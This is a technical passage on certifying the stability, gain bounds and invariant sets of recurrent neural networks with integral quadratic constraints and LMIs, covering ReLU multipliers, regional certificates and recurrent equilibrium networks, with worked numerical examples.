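This is a hard integral quadratic constraint (IQC), meaning that it holds for every T, whereas a soft constraint holds only for the infinite sum. The storage argument needs a hard constraint because it adds up inequalities to an arbitrary final step. The constraint holds for every T because the weights between pairs of neurons and times up to T form a doubly hyperdominant matrix. Cutting the sum off at T removes only zero or negative off-diagonal entries from the remaining rows and columns, so their sums stay at or above zero.

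The remaining step is to give the storage function access to the past. Let x̂ contain the hidden state together with the last N values of v and w, and let r(k) contain the current and the last N values of v and w. The bracket above is a quadratic form in r. Write M for the symmetric matrix that makes rᵀMr equal to twice the bracket. With S(x̂) = x̂ᵀPx̂ and P ⪰ 0, the network is stable at zero and its ordinary gain is below γ if

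S(x̂⁺) − S(x̂) + |y|² − γ²|u|² + rᵀMr < 0

whenever x̂, w and u are not all zero. To turn this into an LMI, collect x̂, w and u into one vector ξ. Every signal in the inequality is a fixed matrix times ξ, so we can write x̂⁺ = Fξ, x̂ = Eξ, y = Yξ, u = Hξ and r = Rξ. The condition becomes

FᵀPF − EᵀPE + YᵀY − γ²HᵀH + RᵀMR ≺ 0,

which is linear in the unknowns P, M and γ². For N = 0 it reduces to the basic test with a doubly hyperdominant Q₀.

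The drawback is a larger storage function. With 20 hidden states, 20 neurons and N = 3, the vector x̂ has 140 entries, so P has 9,870 unknowns instead of 210. The weights Qⱼ add at most 2,800 more.

### Whether a better multiplier could exist

Carrasco, Heath and colleagues (2018) note in *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* that a discrete-time filter must satisfy the conditions on the weights mⱼ to keep the sum Σ w(Mz) nonnegative for every monotone function, so there is no wider class of such filters to search. They also argue that a long enough finite filter can, in principle, replace any infinite one.

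A loop without a suitable multiplier may still be stable for every activation. Carrasco and colleagues conjectured, without proof, that such a loop is unstable for some activation at every gain below the one at which it becomes unstable with a purely linear activation. They also left open whether filters with weights that change over time could succeed where fixed ones fail. Turner still described it as uncertain whether a suitable multiplier is necessary for stability, though he judged from published results that this condition is fairly close to necessary.

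A proof of necessity would settle less for neural networks than for control theory. It would mean that when the search for a multiplier fails, some function with slopes between 0 and 1 makes the loop unstable. But the network uses one particular activation function, and the loop may still be stable with that one.

### Constraints that only ReLU satisfies

ReLU has much more structure than a general slope-restricted function. An output w belongs to an input v exactly when

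w(w − v) = 0,  w ≥ 0,  w − v ≥ 0.

The first condition is quadratic and fits into the LMI directly. Because it is an equality, its weight may be positive or negative. The other two conditions are linear, and a positive semidefinite matrix cannot express them, because a quadratic form takes the same value on a vector and on its negative. *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Multipliers* (Ebihara, Waki and colleagues, 2022) handles these two conditions with copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix K is copositive if sᵀKs ≥ 0 for every vector s with no negative entries. Stacking w − v and w for all neurons gives such a vector, so every copositive K yields a valid constraint.

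Checking whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method is likely to exist. Ebihara and colleagues therefore restrict K to sums of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries, which an SDP can handle. The restriction loses nothing for matrices with up to four rows, which here means up to two neurons. They tested the method on the six-neuron network from their 2020 work, but varied two of its weights over wider ranges, the first by up to 2 and the second by up to 10 in either direction. Adding copositive multipliers to the best existing constraints, which included doubly hyperdominant ones, enlarged the set of weight pairs they could certify. At offsets of 1.0 and 1.4, their earlier test, which uses only the fact that the outputs are nonnegative, succeeded where those existing constraints failed.

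*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) characterizes all the quadratic constraints that ReLU satisfies. For a fixed pattern of input signs across n neurons, the input v and output w are both linear in the absolute values |vᵢ|, so a proposed constraint becomes a quadratic form in nonnegative numbers. The constraint holds for that pattern exactly when the matrix of the form is copositive, so it holds for ReLU if and only if 2ⁿ matrices, one per sign pattern, are copositive. Only ReLU and its mirror image −ReLU(−v) satisfy all the valid constraints.

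They also proved that doubly hyperdominant constraints add nothing beyond the equality and copositive constraints. An off-diagonal entry −p of Q contributes p·wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ), a product of nonnegative numbers, and the diagonal entries only multiply expressions that are zero. ReLU therefore satisfies the constraint without any condition on row or column sums.

The complete set can certify stability in cases where these two families combined cannot. In a loop with four states and four ReLUs, where the feedback is scaled by a factor α, the two families certify stability for α below 0.699, and the complete set does so up to about 1.10. The computing times were similar, at 17.5 and 22.1 seconds for 20 values of α. For 20 neurons, though, the complete set would need more than a million matrix conditions.

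The 2026 paper extends a cheaper subset of the ReLU constraints across time. For a single step, the subset is

(w − v)ᵀK₁(w − v) + wᵀK₂w + 2wᵀK₃(w − v) ≥ 0,

where K₁ and K₂ are symmetric without negative entries, and K₃ may have negative entries only on its diagonal. Each off-diagonal term is a product of two nonnegative numbers, and this remains true if the two numbers come from different time steps. So Vahedi Noori and colleagues attach a nonnegative weight to every pair of neurons at every delay up to N. The resulting family contains all the hard Zames–Falb constraints with the same horizon.

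*Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, tried this with one neuron, on the loop with two states and one ReLU from the previous section. With filters for general slope-restricted functions, the certified range of α grew from 0.65 to 0.911 before levelling off. With filters for ReLU, it reached 221 at the longest horizon tested. No test that covers all slope-restricted functions can certify stability past α = 1.087, because the identity function is one of them and makes the loop unstable there.

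### A two-neuron example

The 2026 paper's numerical example, which it calls academic, is a loop with four states, two neurons, two inputs and one output, which is the output of the first neuron. The paper computes upper bounds on the loop's ordinary ℓ2 gain with four methods. The dynamic methods use the filters described above. The static methods treat N + 1 consecutive steps as one step of a bigger network and apply the N = 0 constraints inside each block, so no constraint links the activations in one block to those in the next. The table gives each bound and the average solve time over ten runs.

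| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope-restricted, dynamic | 14.22 (0.39 s) | 1.787 (0.40 s) | 1.698 (0.57 s) | 1.698 (0.76 s) |
| Slope-restricted, static | 14.22 (0.43 s) | 8.910 (0.31 s) | 6.473 (0.36 s) | 3.308 (0.50 s) |
| ReLU, dynamic | 4.017 (0.46 s) | 1.554 (0.62 s) | 1.300 (0.90 s) | 1.136 (1.34 s) |
| ReLU, static | 4.017 (0.41 s) | 3.761 (0.36 s) | 3.410 (0.57 s) | 2.357 (0.79 s) |

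In the dynamic rows, the bound cannot get worse as N grows. Any certificate for horizon N becomes one for N + 1 if the additional delay gets zero weight in the multiplier and, to keep the inequality strict, a tiny positive weight in the storage function. A floating-point solver may still return a slightly larger bound.

If both activations are replaced by the identity, the loop is linear and its frequency response peaks at about 1.698. The identity has slope 1 everywhere, so it belongs to the slope-restricted class, and no valid bound for that class can be lower than this peak. The dynamic method reaches this value at N = 2, so its bound is exact and N = 3 brings no improvement. The basic approach, which has no time coupling, overstates the value by a factor of eight.

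The ReLU loop has a smaller gain. A single pulse of size 1 on the first input immediately produces an output of 1, and the feedback then holds both neurons at zero. The true gain is therefore at least 1, so the bound of 1.136 is at most 14% too high. Such tight bounds for two neurons give little indication of how the method would perform with several hundred, where the enlarged storage function would require a lot of computation.

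### Why the couplings fail for two runs

The coupled constraints need not hold for the changes Δv and Δw between two runs, so they cannot be applied to these changes to bound the incremental gain. The two ReLUs in the previous section, whose inputs rose from 0 to 1 and from −2 to 0, have Δv = (1, 2) and Δw = (1, 0), which the coupled inequality excludes. Both neurons apply the same function, but their inputs move over different parts of its graph.

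Every coupling of that kind therefore fails. Suppose Q is doubly hyperdominant with a negative off-diagonal entry Qᵢⱼ. If neuron i undergoes the first change, neuron j the second, and the other neurons stay fixed, then ΔwᵀQ(Δv − Δw) = 2Qᵢⱼ, which is negative. So for ReLU, Q must be diagonal. The same is true for tanh, as can be shown by moving neuron i slightly near zero and neuron j while it is saturated. Because i and j can also represent one neuron at two different times, Zames–Falb filters fail in the same way, even with a single neuron.

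Kulkarni and Safonov published this negative result for stability multipliers in 2002, in *Incremental positivity nonpreservation by stability multipliers*. The same problem came up again with feed-forward networks. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP, an SDP method for bounding a network's Lipschitz constant, which originally allowed multipliers that couple pairs of neurons. Pauli, Koch and colleagues gave a counterexample to that version in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, and the valid form of LipSDP uses diagonal multipliers.

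The fact that all neurons share the ReLU function yields no additional quadratic inequalities in the changes Δv and Δw of a layer's inputs and outputs. For any s between 0 and 1, a ReLU input that moves from −(1 − s) to s changes by 1 while the output changes by s. Each neuron can have its own s, so the possible changes of a ReLU layer are all those with Δwᵢ = sᵢΔvᵢ, where each sᵢ is chosen freely between 0 and 1. Neurons with unrelated slope-restricted activations can produce only these same changes, so every quadratic inequality in Δv and Δw that holds for ReLU also holds for them.

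Some coupled constraints on differences are nevertheless valid. Vahedi Noori and colleagues first conjectured that the diagonal multipliers already give every valid incremental constraint for ReLU, and then found that they do not. One coupled inequality that always holds is

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0.

Its proof uses only the slope restriction of each neuron separately. The paper also gives an exact test for any incremental constraint on n neurons, which requires 4ⁿ matrices to be copositive. For a feed-forward network with three ReLUs, diagonal multipliers gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528 in 0.3 seconds, and adding the new coupled inequality did not change it. The complete incremental set lowered the bound to 1.1817 in 3.6 seconds. The largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so this bound is essentially exact. The improvement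 comes from using the slope ranges of several neurons jointly, but the number of conditions makes this impractical beyond a few neurons.

The two-neuron loop in the table has an ordinary gain of at most 1.136, but its incremental gain is at least about 1.698. A large steady input keeps both ReLUs active, so small changes to the input pass through the linear loop, whose gain is about 1.698. Treating the ordinary bound as a limit on sensitivity to input changes would therefore understate that sensitivity by about a third or more. The basic incremental test is not useful here either, because its bound cannot be below 14.22, a value that already relies on coupling between the neurons.

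Biases cause a milder version of the problem even for a single run. A network with biases usually has a nonzero equilibrium, and stability analysis measures signals relative to it. Neuron i then applies σ(vᵢ* + v) − σ(vᵢ*), where vᵢ* is its input at equilibrium, and this function differs from neuron to neuron. The constraints that couple neurons are no longer valid, and neither are the ReLU constraints for any neuron with nonzero vᵢ*. Each neuron's shifted function is still time-invariant and slope-restricted, so a separate Zames–Falb filter for each neuron remains valid.

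## Bounding where the hidden state can go: invariant ellipsoids, intervals and regional certificates

An ℓ2-gain bound gives no fixed limit on the state when the input never stops. If the input to Network A is at most 0.1 in magnitude, its energy over T steps can reach 0.01T. The gain of 5 then limits the state only to 0.5√T. By the fourth step, this is no tighter than the limit of 1 that tanh already imposes. Bounding the hidden state for all time under a persistent disturbance requires an invariant set, which the state cannot leave once inside.

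### Deriving the invariant ellipsoid

Take the plain network without biases and suppose that |u| ≤ ū at every step. Let S(x) = xᵀPx as before, and ask that for some α between 0 and 1

S(x⁺) ≤ α S(x) + (1 − α)|u|²/ū².

Since |u|²/ū² ≤ 1, any state with S(x) ≤ 1 has S(x⁺) ≤ α + (1 − α) = 1. By induction, a run that starts in the ellipsoid S(x) ≤ 1 stays there. A run that starts outside approaches the ellipsoid, because each step multiplies the excess of S over 1 by at most α.

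The activation enters through the sector bound, as in the gain test. Adding 2(v − w)ᵀΛw to the inequality and requiring the result for all x, w and u gives

```
[ −αP     WᵀΛ       0              ]
[ ΛW      P − 2Λ    ΛU             ]  ⪯  0
[ 0       UᵀΛ      −((1−α)/ū²) I   ]
```

The argument concerns a single run, so a doubly hyperdominant matrix Q may replace Λ. When Λ is diagonal, the same matrix can also be applied to the difference between two runs, where it bounds how far apart they can drift if their inputs never differ by more than ū.

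Because α multiplies the unknown P, the condition is an LMI only when α is fixed. The usual remedy is to solve one SDP for each α on a grid. A small α requires the effect of past states to decay quickly, while an α near 1 leaves little allowance for the input, so the ellipsoid has to be large. For each α, the SDP can minimize the ellipsoid's volume by maximizing log det P, or minimize its extent in a direction of interest.

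For Network A with |u| ≤ 0.1, the best P for a given α is 100(1 − α)(1 − 0.64/α), and the state stays within 1/√P. This gives a bound of 0.62 at α = 0.7, 0.50 at α = 0.8 and 0.59 at α = 0.9. No certificate exists for α ≤ 0.64. At the best value, α = 0.8 with P = Λ = 4, the quadratic form of the matrix is

−4(w − 0.8x − u)² − 0.64(x − 5u)²,

which is never positive.

The δISS bound was also 0.5, well above the true limit of about 0.39, which solves x = tanh(0.8x + 0.1). The ellipsoid test cannot give a smaller bound, because the identity also satisfies the sector bound, and the network with the identity in place of tanh reaches 0.5 in the limit. Evaluating tanh directly removes the gap. If |x| ≤ 0.5, the next state is at most tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46 in size, the one after that is at most 0.44, and the bounds keep falling towards 0.39.

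Persistent inputs of limited size also arise outside neural networks. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (Escudero, Chong and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who falsifies the sensor readings of a linear plant. The attack may continue forever, but to avoid an alarm the attacker must keep the fault detector's error signal inside a known ellipsoid. The paper's continuous-time condition has the same structure as the one above, with a multiplier in the role of α. The condition can also include the assumption that the plant's state is still in its safe region, which makes the computed ellipsoid smaller.

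### Ellipsoids, boxes and polytopes

Some invariant boxes follow from the architecture alone. In *chaos-free* networks, a gated recurrent architecture, each new state is a sum of two products, each smaller than 1 in size. *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the box from −2 to 2 in every coordinate is therefore invariant for any weights and any input. Like the range of −1 to 1 for a tanh state, this box gives no information about a particular network.

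Interval arithmetic is enough to compute a tighter box, but it bounds each coordinate separately and ignores how the coordinates move together. Suppose that W rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.9. Without input, the state of xₜ₊₁ = tanh(W xₜ) gets at least 10% closer to zero at every step, so every disc centered at zero is invariant. Interval arithmetic, however, multiplies the half-width of a small box by about 0.9√2 ≈ 1.27 at each step. A starting box of ±0.01 grows to about ±0.11 in ten steps and eventually settles at about ±0.73, although the true state is within 0.005 of zero after ten steps.

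An ellipsoid handles the rotation without loss but fits a box badly. Take 100 copies of Network A, each with its own input of at most 0.1. Their joint state can come close to any corner of a box with half-width 0.39. Any single ellipsoid centred at zero that contains this box must extend to at least 0.39 × √100 = 3.9 in the direction of some neuron, although tanh already limits each neuron to 1. The intersection of invariant sets is invariant, so one can instead compute an ellipsoid for each neuron and intersect them, but this requires solving 100 programs.

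Polytopes, which are intersections of half-spaces, can capture both corners and correlations, but it is difficult to choose the directions of their faces. In *Reach-SDP*, Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) fix these directions in advance and solve one SDP per face to place it as tightly as possible. They find the result very tight when the directions are well chosen, but they consider choosing them prohibitively hard in higher dimensions and recommend ellipsoids there.

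### Slope bounds that hold only in a region

Some systems have no global certificate because they are not globally stable. In xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − tanh(xₜ), for example, the state would grow by 20% per step without the tanh correction, which can never exceed 1 in size. Runs that start within about 5 of zero converge to it. Farther out, the correction is too small to offset the growth, so the state diverges. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) notes that, in general, an unstable plant with hard actuator limits needs a regional certificate, because LMIs built on global sector bounds give global guarantees.

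La Bella and colleagues show why the global test must fail here. The sector between slopes 0 and 1 contains both the zero function and the identity, so a global certificate needs a single P that proves stability when either one replaces every activation. With zero in place of tanh, the example becomes xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ, which is unstable. The test fails for the same reason on any controller that contains an integrator.

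Their remedy raises the lower edge of the sector. For |v| ≤ 1.915, tanh(v)/v is at least 1/2, and for |v| up to about 5 it is at least 1/5. In general, a parameter h > 0 sets the lower edge at h/(1 + h), and the sector then holds only for |v| up to a limit v̄(h), which falls as h rises. The matrix inequality uses this narrower sector, and one extra inequality per neuron keeps v within the limit for every state in the ellipsoid. The narrower sector therefore holds inside the ellipsoid, so S decreases and the next state is also inside. In the example, a lower edge just above 0.2 proves that x² decreases, which certifies almost the whole interval from −5 to 5.

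La Bella and colleagues prove that a suitable h exists if and only if the system is stable with every activation replaced by the identity, though the certified region may be tiny. Because h multiplies another unknown, their algorithm first looks for a small h that admits a solution, then raises it in steps and keeps the largest ellipsoid it finds. They also used the proof assistant Coq to verify the narrowed sector for particular values of h. The region can also have other shapes. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) treats the function that defines the region as an unknown in the optimization and adds a constraint that forces the region to be invariant.

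Comparing two runs requires a bound on slopes between any two points, which is harder to satisfy. Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025) derive such a bound for sigmoid-shaped activations in *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*. For any h > 1, the slope is at least 1 − 1/h on an interval around zero. For tanh, h = 4 gives slopes of at least 0.75 for |v| up to 0.55. In the example above, two nearby runs are certain to approach each other at the next step only where the slope of tanh exceeds 0.2, that is, within about 1.44 of zero. The region of contraction in the ordinary distance is thus less than a third as wide as the region from which every run converges.

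Ravasio and colleagues use the bound to design an observer, which estimates the hidden state from measurements, and a feedback law for a plant modelled by a recurrent network. Disturbances and measurement noise lie in known ellipsoids, and the LMIs give ellipsoids that the estimation error and the controlled state cannot leave. The closed loop is δISS within the ellipsoid for the controlled state. A parameter γ scales the ellipsoid and corresponds to α = 1 − 1/γ in the derivation above, so the design again requires a search over α. The procedure starts with the global sector and raises γ in steps. If no value up to a chosen maximum works, it narrows the sector and starts again with γ = 1. Under mild conditions on the model, the central inequality always has a solution for a narrow enough sector, but the procedure can still fail if the disturbances are too large for the region that remains.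 Because this region may be small, they also embed the feedback law in a predictive controller that steers the state towards the region from further away.

Network B needs a different kind of regional bound. Its update has slope 1.5 at zero, and a sector whose upper edge is 1 always allows that slope. But tanh is much flatter around the rest point at 0.858. If |u| ≤ 0.1 and the state lies between 0.6 and 1, the input to tanh is at least 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the next state is at least tanh(0.8) ≈ 0.664 and below 1. The interval [0.6, 1] therefore maps into itself. At inputs of 0.8 or more, the slope of tanh is at most 1 − 0.664² ≈ 0.56, so each step multiplies the gap between two runs in this interval with the same input u by at most 1.5 × 0.56 ≈ 0.84.

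Network B is thus contracting on [0.6, 1] for inputs up to 0.1, although no global certificate exists. Its incremental gain there is at most 0.56/(1 − 0.84) ≈ 3.5. Repeating the interval calculation from [0.664, 1] narrows the range to roughly [0.80, 0.89], where the rate is about 0.54. By symmetry, [−1, −0.6] has the same properties, which is how the network holds its bit. The certificate depends on the input limit, because no interval of positive states is invariant if the input may exceed about 0.208 in size.

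The incremental LMI can prove the same result if (0.56Δv − Δw)Δw ≥ 0 replaces the global slope restriction, since the weight 1.5 then acts like 1.5 × 0.56 = 0.84. For a network with many neurons, the hard part is finding a region that the hidden state cannot leave and in which enough neurons are saturated.

### Reachable sets step by step

An invariant set must contain the state at all future times, so if a task lasts only a few steps, a separate set for each step can be much smaller. Reach-SDP computes such sets for a linear plant controlled by a feed-forward ReLU network, a loop that is recurrent because the plant carries the state. One SDP combines quadratic constraints on the starting set, on the activations and on the set after one step. The set it returns becomes the starting set for the next step. The SDP's vector of unknown signals includes a constant entry of 1, so the quadratic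 form can also handle biases and linear constraints such as w ≥ 0. Clipping the control to its permitted range adds two more ReLU layers.

Hu and colleagues tested the method over short horizons on two small neural network controllers trained to imitate a model predictive controller. The first controlled a double integrator, whose states are position and velocity, and had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Using polytopes with eight faces, they proved that every trajectory starting with a position between 2.5 and 3 and a velocity within 0.25 of zero reaches a small box around zero in six steps without breaking the limits on the state. The second controlled a quadrotor with six states and had two layers of 32 neurons. Using ten ellipsoids, one for each 0.1-second step, they proved that the quadrotor reaches a target region after one second.

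Each SDP starts from a set that is already too large, so errors accumulate. If the loop contracts and the sets have a suitable shape, earlier errors shrink at each step and the total error levels off. Otherwise the sets can keep growing while the true states stay close together, as the boxes did in the rotation example. Exact representations such as hybrid zonotopes, which use binary variables to describe nonconvex sets, avoid these errors, but their descriptions can become very large.

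One can also fix the ellipsoid's shape and let only its size vary over time. Quan, Kim and Chung (2023), in *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification*, do this for a tanh recurrent network that steers a car. They trained it to imitate a predictive controller that knew the future speed, on data from Korean national highways with speeds between 70 and 100 km/h. Their analysis treats the change in speed as an uncertain part of the vehicle model. The state at step k satisfies S ≤ σₖ, where

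σₖ₊₁ = ρ²σₖ + μ_d|d|² + μ_φ|φₖ|².

Here d is an unknown but bounded disturbance, φₖ is the effect of road curvature, which the car can estimate as it drives, and ρ is the decay rate. The ellipsoid grows in a bend and shrinks afterwards. With ρ = 0.9, μ_d = 1 and two disturbance components of at most 0.01, the disturbance adds 0.0002 per step, and its total contribution levels off at 0.0002/0.19 ≈ 0.00105. With ρ = 1, that contribution would grow without limit.

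In a simulated test with curves and speeds outside the training data, the car's lateral error stayed within the computed bound. Quan and colleagues don't report the network's size or quantify how loose the bound was. Their matrix condition cannot hold as printed because it requires the weight on the activation constraint to be positive definite. The proof needs only a symmetric matrix that dominates the sector constraint's matrix, which has negative entries, so the numerical result presumably comes from this weaker condition.

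An invariant set built from many small boxes can have almost any shape. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space of a ReLU network model into such boxes. The engineer chooses the input, so the goal is a control invariant set, in which every state has some permitted control that keeps the next state inside. The algorithm starts with the safe boxes and repeatedly keeps only those from which it can prove, using interval bounds and mixed-integer optimization, that a control leads back into the current set. It must stop because the number of boxes is finite. Finer boxes can give a larger invariant set, but their number grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. With ten divisions per coordinate, a 20-dimensional hidden state needs 10²⁰ boxes, whereas an ellipsoid centred at zero needs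 only the 210 free entries of P.

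## Building the guarantee into the network's parameters

The certificates described so far apply to networks whose weights are already fixed. If the solver finds no certificate, the main remedy is to train again. Many settings of the weights usually fit the same data about equally well, so one can instead restrict training to networks that pass the test. Every candidate then has a certificate. The test still rejects some good networks, but this does less harm because training has to find only one good network among those that pass.

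The argument for building in the guarantee is strongest for models of physical systems. Revay and colleagues note that a fitted model with internal feedback is often unstable even when the system that generated the data is stable. The argument fails if no network that satisfies the certificate can do the task, so the range of networks a method can represent matters a lot.

### From a weight bound to a convex set

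The simplest restriction keeps the largest singular value of W below 1, for instance by shrinking W after each training step. This fixes P = Λ = I in the contraction LMI and leaves only W free. The permitted matrices form a convex ball, so the constraint is easy to enforce. Miller and Hardt's stable recurrent networks of 2019 fix the certificate in this way, which Revay and colleagues say significantly reduces expressibility. For example, the two-neuron matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) satisfies the LMI with P = diag(1, 6) but lies outside the ball. Fixing P = diag(1, 6) instead would admit this matrix and exclude others.

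If P may vary with the weights, the set of permitted weights is no longer convex. Manchester and colleagues show this with two linear systems, one whose matrix has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) and one whose matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both are stable because their largest eigenvalue is 0.5. The average of the two matrices has rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 0.25) and an eigenvalue of 1.25, so it gives an unstable system. A training step that moves halfway from one stable system to another can therefore produce an unstable one.

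The remedy is to write the same system redundantly. Multiply xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ by an invertible matrix E and set F = EA, which gives E xₜ₊₁ = F xₜ. The system is stable if some Π ≻ 0 satisfies

```
[ E + Eᵀ − Π    Fᵀ ]
[ F             Π  ]  ≻  0
```

The matrix (E − Π)ᵀΠ⁻¹(E − Π) is positive semidefinite, so EᵀΠ⁻¹E ⪰ E + Eᵀ − Π. By the LMI, E + Eᵀ − Π ≻ FᵀΠ⁻¹F, and therefore EᵀΠ⁻¹E ≻ FᵀΠ⁻¹F. With P = EᵀΠ⁻¹E, this is P − AᵀPA ≻ 0. Conversely, a stable A with certificate P satisfies the LMI if we take E = Π = P, so the redundant form still covers every stable A.

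The LMI is jointly linear in E, F and Π, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. The first matrix above has a solution with E = Π = diag(1, 6), and the second has one with E = Π = diag(6, 1). Multiplying each matrix by its E leaves it unchanged, because E multiplies its only nonzero row by 1. The average of the two F matrices is therefore the unstable matrix, and the average of the two E matrices is 3.5I. The averaged system's matrix is the unstable matrix divided by 3.5, so its largest eigenvalue is 1.25/3.5 ≈ 0.36.

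Revay and Manchester (2019), in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this form for networks in which E times the next state equals σ of a linear function of the current state and input. They kept Π diagonal, so it weights each neuron separately. Since no activation has a slope above 1, σ then cannot lengthen a difference between two runs, and the linear condition carries over. They reported that these networks trained faster and performed better than earlier stable networks and plain recurrent networks.

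A diagonal Π still excludes some stable linear systems. In 2020, Revay and colleagues removed this restriction by giving the activations their own multiplier Λ. The products of Λ with the weights become new unknowns, just as EA became F. The resulting set is convex in the weights, the certificate, the multiplier and the gain bound γ, and it contains every stable linear system and every network from the 2019 set. But the training loss remains nonconvex, because the output depends on the weights through many repeated steps.

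Training must also keep an LMI satisfied at every step. Revay and colleagues added a logarithmic barrier to the loss, which grows without limit as the LMI comes close to being violated, and shortened any step that would violate it. For a model with only 10 states, an epoch took 37.6 seconds on a desktop CPU, compared with 18.7 seconds for an LSTM (a widely used gated recurrent network) and 10.1 seconds for a plain recurrent network.

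The test problem was a chain of four masses joined by nonlinear springs, where the model had to predict the position of the last mass from the force on the first. All models did best at the input amplitude of the training data. The errors of the LSTM and the plain network rose quickly at other amplitudes, while the stable models degraded much more slowly. At the training amplitude, the new model fitted about as well as the LSTM but was much less sensitive to input changes.

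### The recurrent equilibrium network

The recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which Revay and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no barrier. It is the Lur'e form with a nonzero D₁₁. The next state is still A xₜ + B₁ wₜ + B₂ uₜ + bₓ and the output C₂ xₜ + D₂₁ wₜ + D₂₂ uₜ + bₒ, but the activations now satisfy

wₜ = σ(D₁₁ wₜ + C₁ xₜ + D₁₂ uₜ + bᵥ).

Since w appears on both sides, a solver must find w at every step. The equation may have several solutions or none. With one ReLU neuron and D₁₁ = 2, the equation w = max(0, 2w − 1) has the solutions 0 and 1, and w = max(0, 2w + 1) has no solution. The network is well-posed, meaning that there is exactly one solution for every state and input, if some positive diagonal Λ satisfies

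2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ ≻ 0.

For one neuron, this condition is D₁₁ < 1. The condition makes the solution unique. If two solutions differed by Δw, then Δv = D₁₁Δw, and the slope restriction would give 2(D₁₁Δw − Δw)ᵀΛΔw ≥ 0. The left side equals −Δwᵀ(2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ)Δw, which is negative unless Δw = 0. In an acyclic REN, D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, so each neuron depends only on those before it, and one can compute w neuron by neuron without an iterative solver.

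A REN is contracting if some P ≻ 0 and positive diagonal Λ satisfy

```
[ P       −C₁ᵀΛ                 ]     [ Aᵀ  ]
[ −ΛC₁    2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ     ]  −  [ B₁ᵀ ] P [ A  B₁ ]  ≻  0
```

For the plain network this is the contraction test from before with the signs reversed. The well-posedness condition is the lower right block, so any network that passes is well-posed. Now put F = EA, B̃ = EB₁, C̃ = ΛC₁ and D̃ = ΛD₁₁, and proceed as in the linear case. The condition becomes

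```
[ E + Eᵀ − Π    −C̃ᵀ             Fᵀ ]
[ −C̃            2Λ − D̃ − D̃ᵀ    B̃ᵀ ]  ≻  0
[ F             B̃               Π  ]
```

which is linear in all the unknowns.

### From free numbers to a contracting network

Every block of this matrix contains an unknown that appears nowhere else or can be adjusted to fit, so one can choose the whole matrix first and then compute the network from it. The construction for an acyclic REN with n states and q neurons is as follows.

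1. Fill a square matrix X of size 2n + q with any numbers and compute H = XᵀX + εI, where ε is a small positive constant. H is positive definite, because zᵀHz = |Xz|² + ε|z|².
2. Cut H into blocks of sizes n, q and n, and read off Π = H₃₃, F = H₃₁, B̃ = H₃₂ and C̃ = −H₂₁.
3. Take any n × n matrix Y and set E = ½(H₁₁ + Π + Y − Yᵀ). Then E + Eᵀ − Π = H₁₁, as the LMI requires. E is invertible because E + Eᵀ is positive definite.
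4. Split H₂₂ into its diagonal and the rest. Half the diagonal is Λ, and D̃ is the part below the diagonal with its sign reversed. Then 2Λ − D̃ − D̃ᵀ = H₂₂.
5. Recover the weights A = E⁻¹F, B₁ = E⁻¹B̃, C₁ = Λ⁻¹C̃ and D₁₁ = Λ⁻¹D̃. The other weights and the biases do not affect contraction and stay free.

In this direct parameterization, X, Y and the remaining weights can take any values and the network is always contracting, so ordinary gradient descent can train it without checking an LMI. The construction covers every acyclic REN that satisfies the LMI, because one can scale a solution up until its smallest eigenvalue exceeds ε, subtract εI, and take a square root of the result.

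Step 4 depends on D₁₁. Without it, the middle block would have to equal the diagonal matrix 2Λ, but that block of XᵀX is generally not diagonal. The implicit layer makes the network more flexible and the unconstrained construction easy.

With one state and one neuron, X has three rows. Take the rows (0.6, 0, 0), (−0.8, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and ignore ε. Then

```
          [  1     −0.8    0 ]
H = XᵀX = [ −0.8    2      1 ]
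          [  0      1      1 ]
```

Step 2 gives Π = 1, F = 0, B̃ = 1 and C̃ = 0.8. Step 3 gives E = ½(1 + 1) = 1, and step 4 gives Λ = 1. If D₁₂ = 1 and the free B₂ and biases are zero, the network is Network A, xₜ₊₁ = tanh(0.8 xₜ + uₜ).

Suppose training now changes the entry −0.8 to −1.5, so C₁ has the same weight as Network B. H₁₁ also depends on this entry and rises to 2.61, so E rises to about 1.8 and B₁ falls to 0.55. The result is xₜ₊₁ = 0.55 tanh(1.5 xₜ + uₜ), whose steepest slope is 0.83. If the entry is −t, the steepest slope is 2t/(1.36 + t²), which never exceeds 0.86.

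The construction uses redundant parameters. For a REN with 75 states and 150 neurons, X has 90,000 entries, while A, B₁, C₁ and D₁₁ together have 50,625.

### Gain and passivity

The same method can impose a property on the network's response to changes of input. Revay and colleagues state it as an incremental IQC. Earlier sections used such constraints to describe the activation, but here the constraint describes the whole network. Three matrices Q ⪯ 0, S and R define it. For any two runs and every final time T,

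Σ (ΔyᵀQΔy + 2ΔuᵀSΔy + ΔuᵀRΔu) ≥ −d,

where d depends only on the two starting states and is zero if they are equal.

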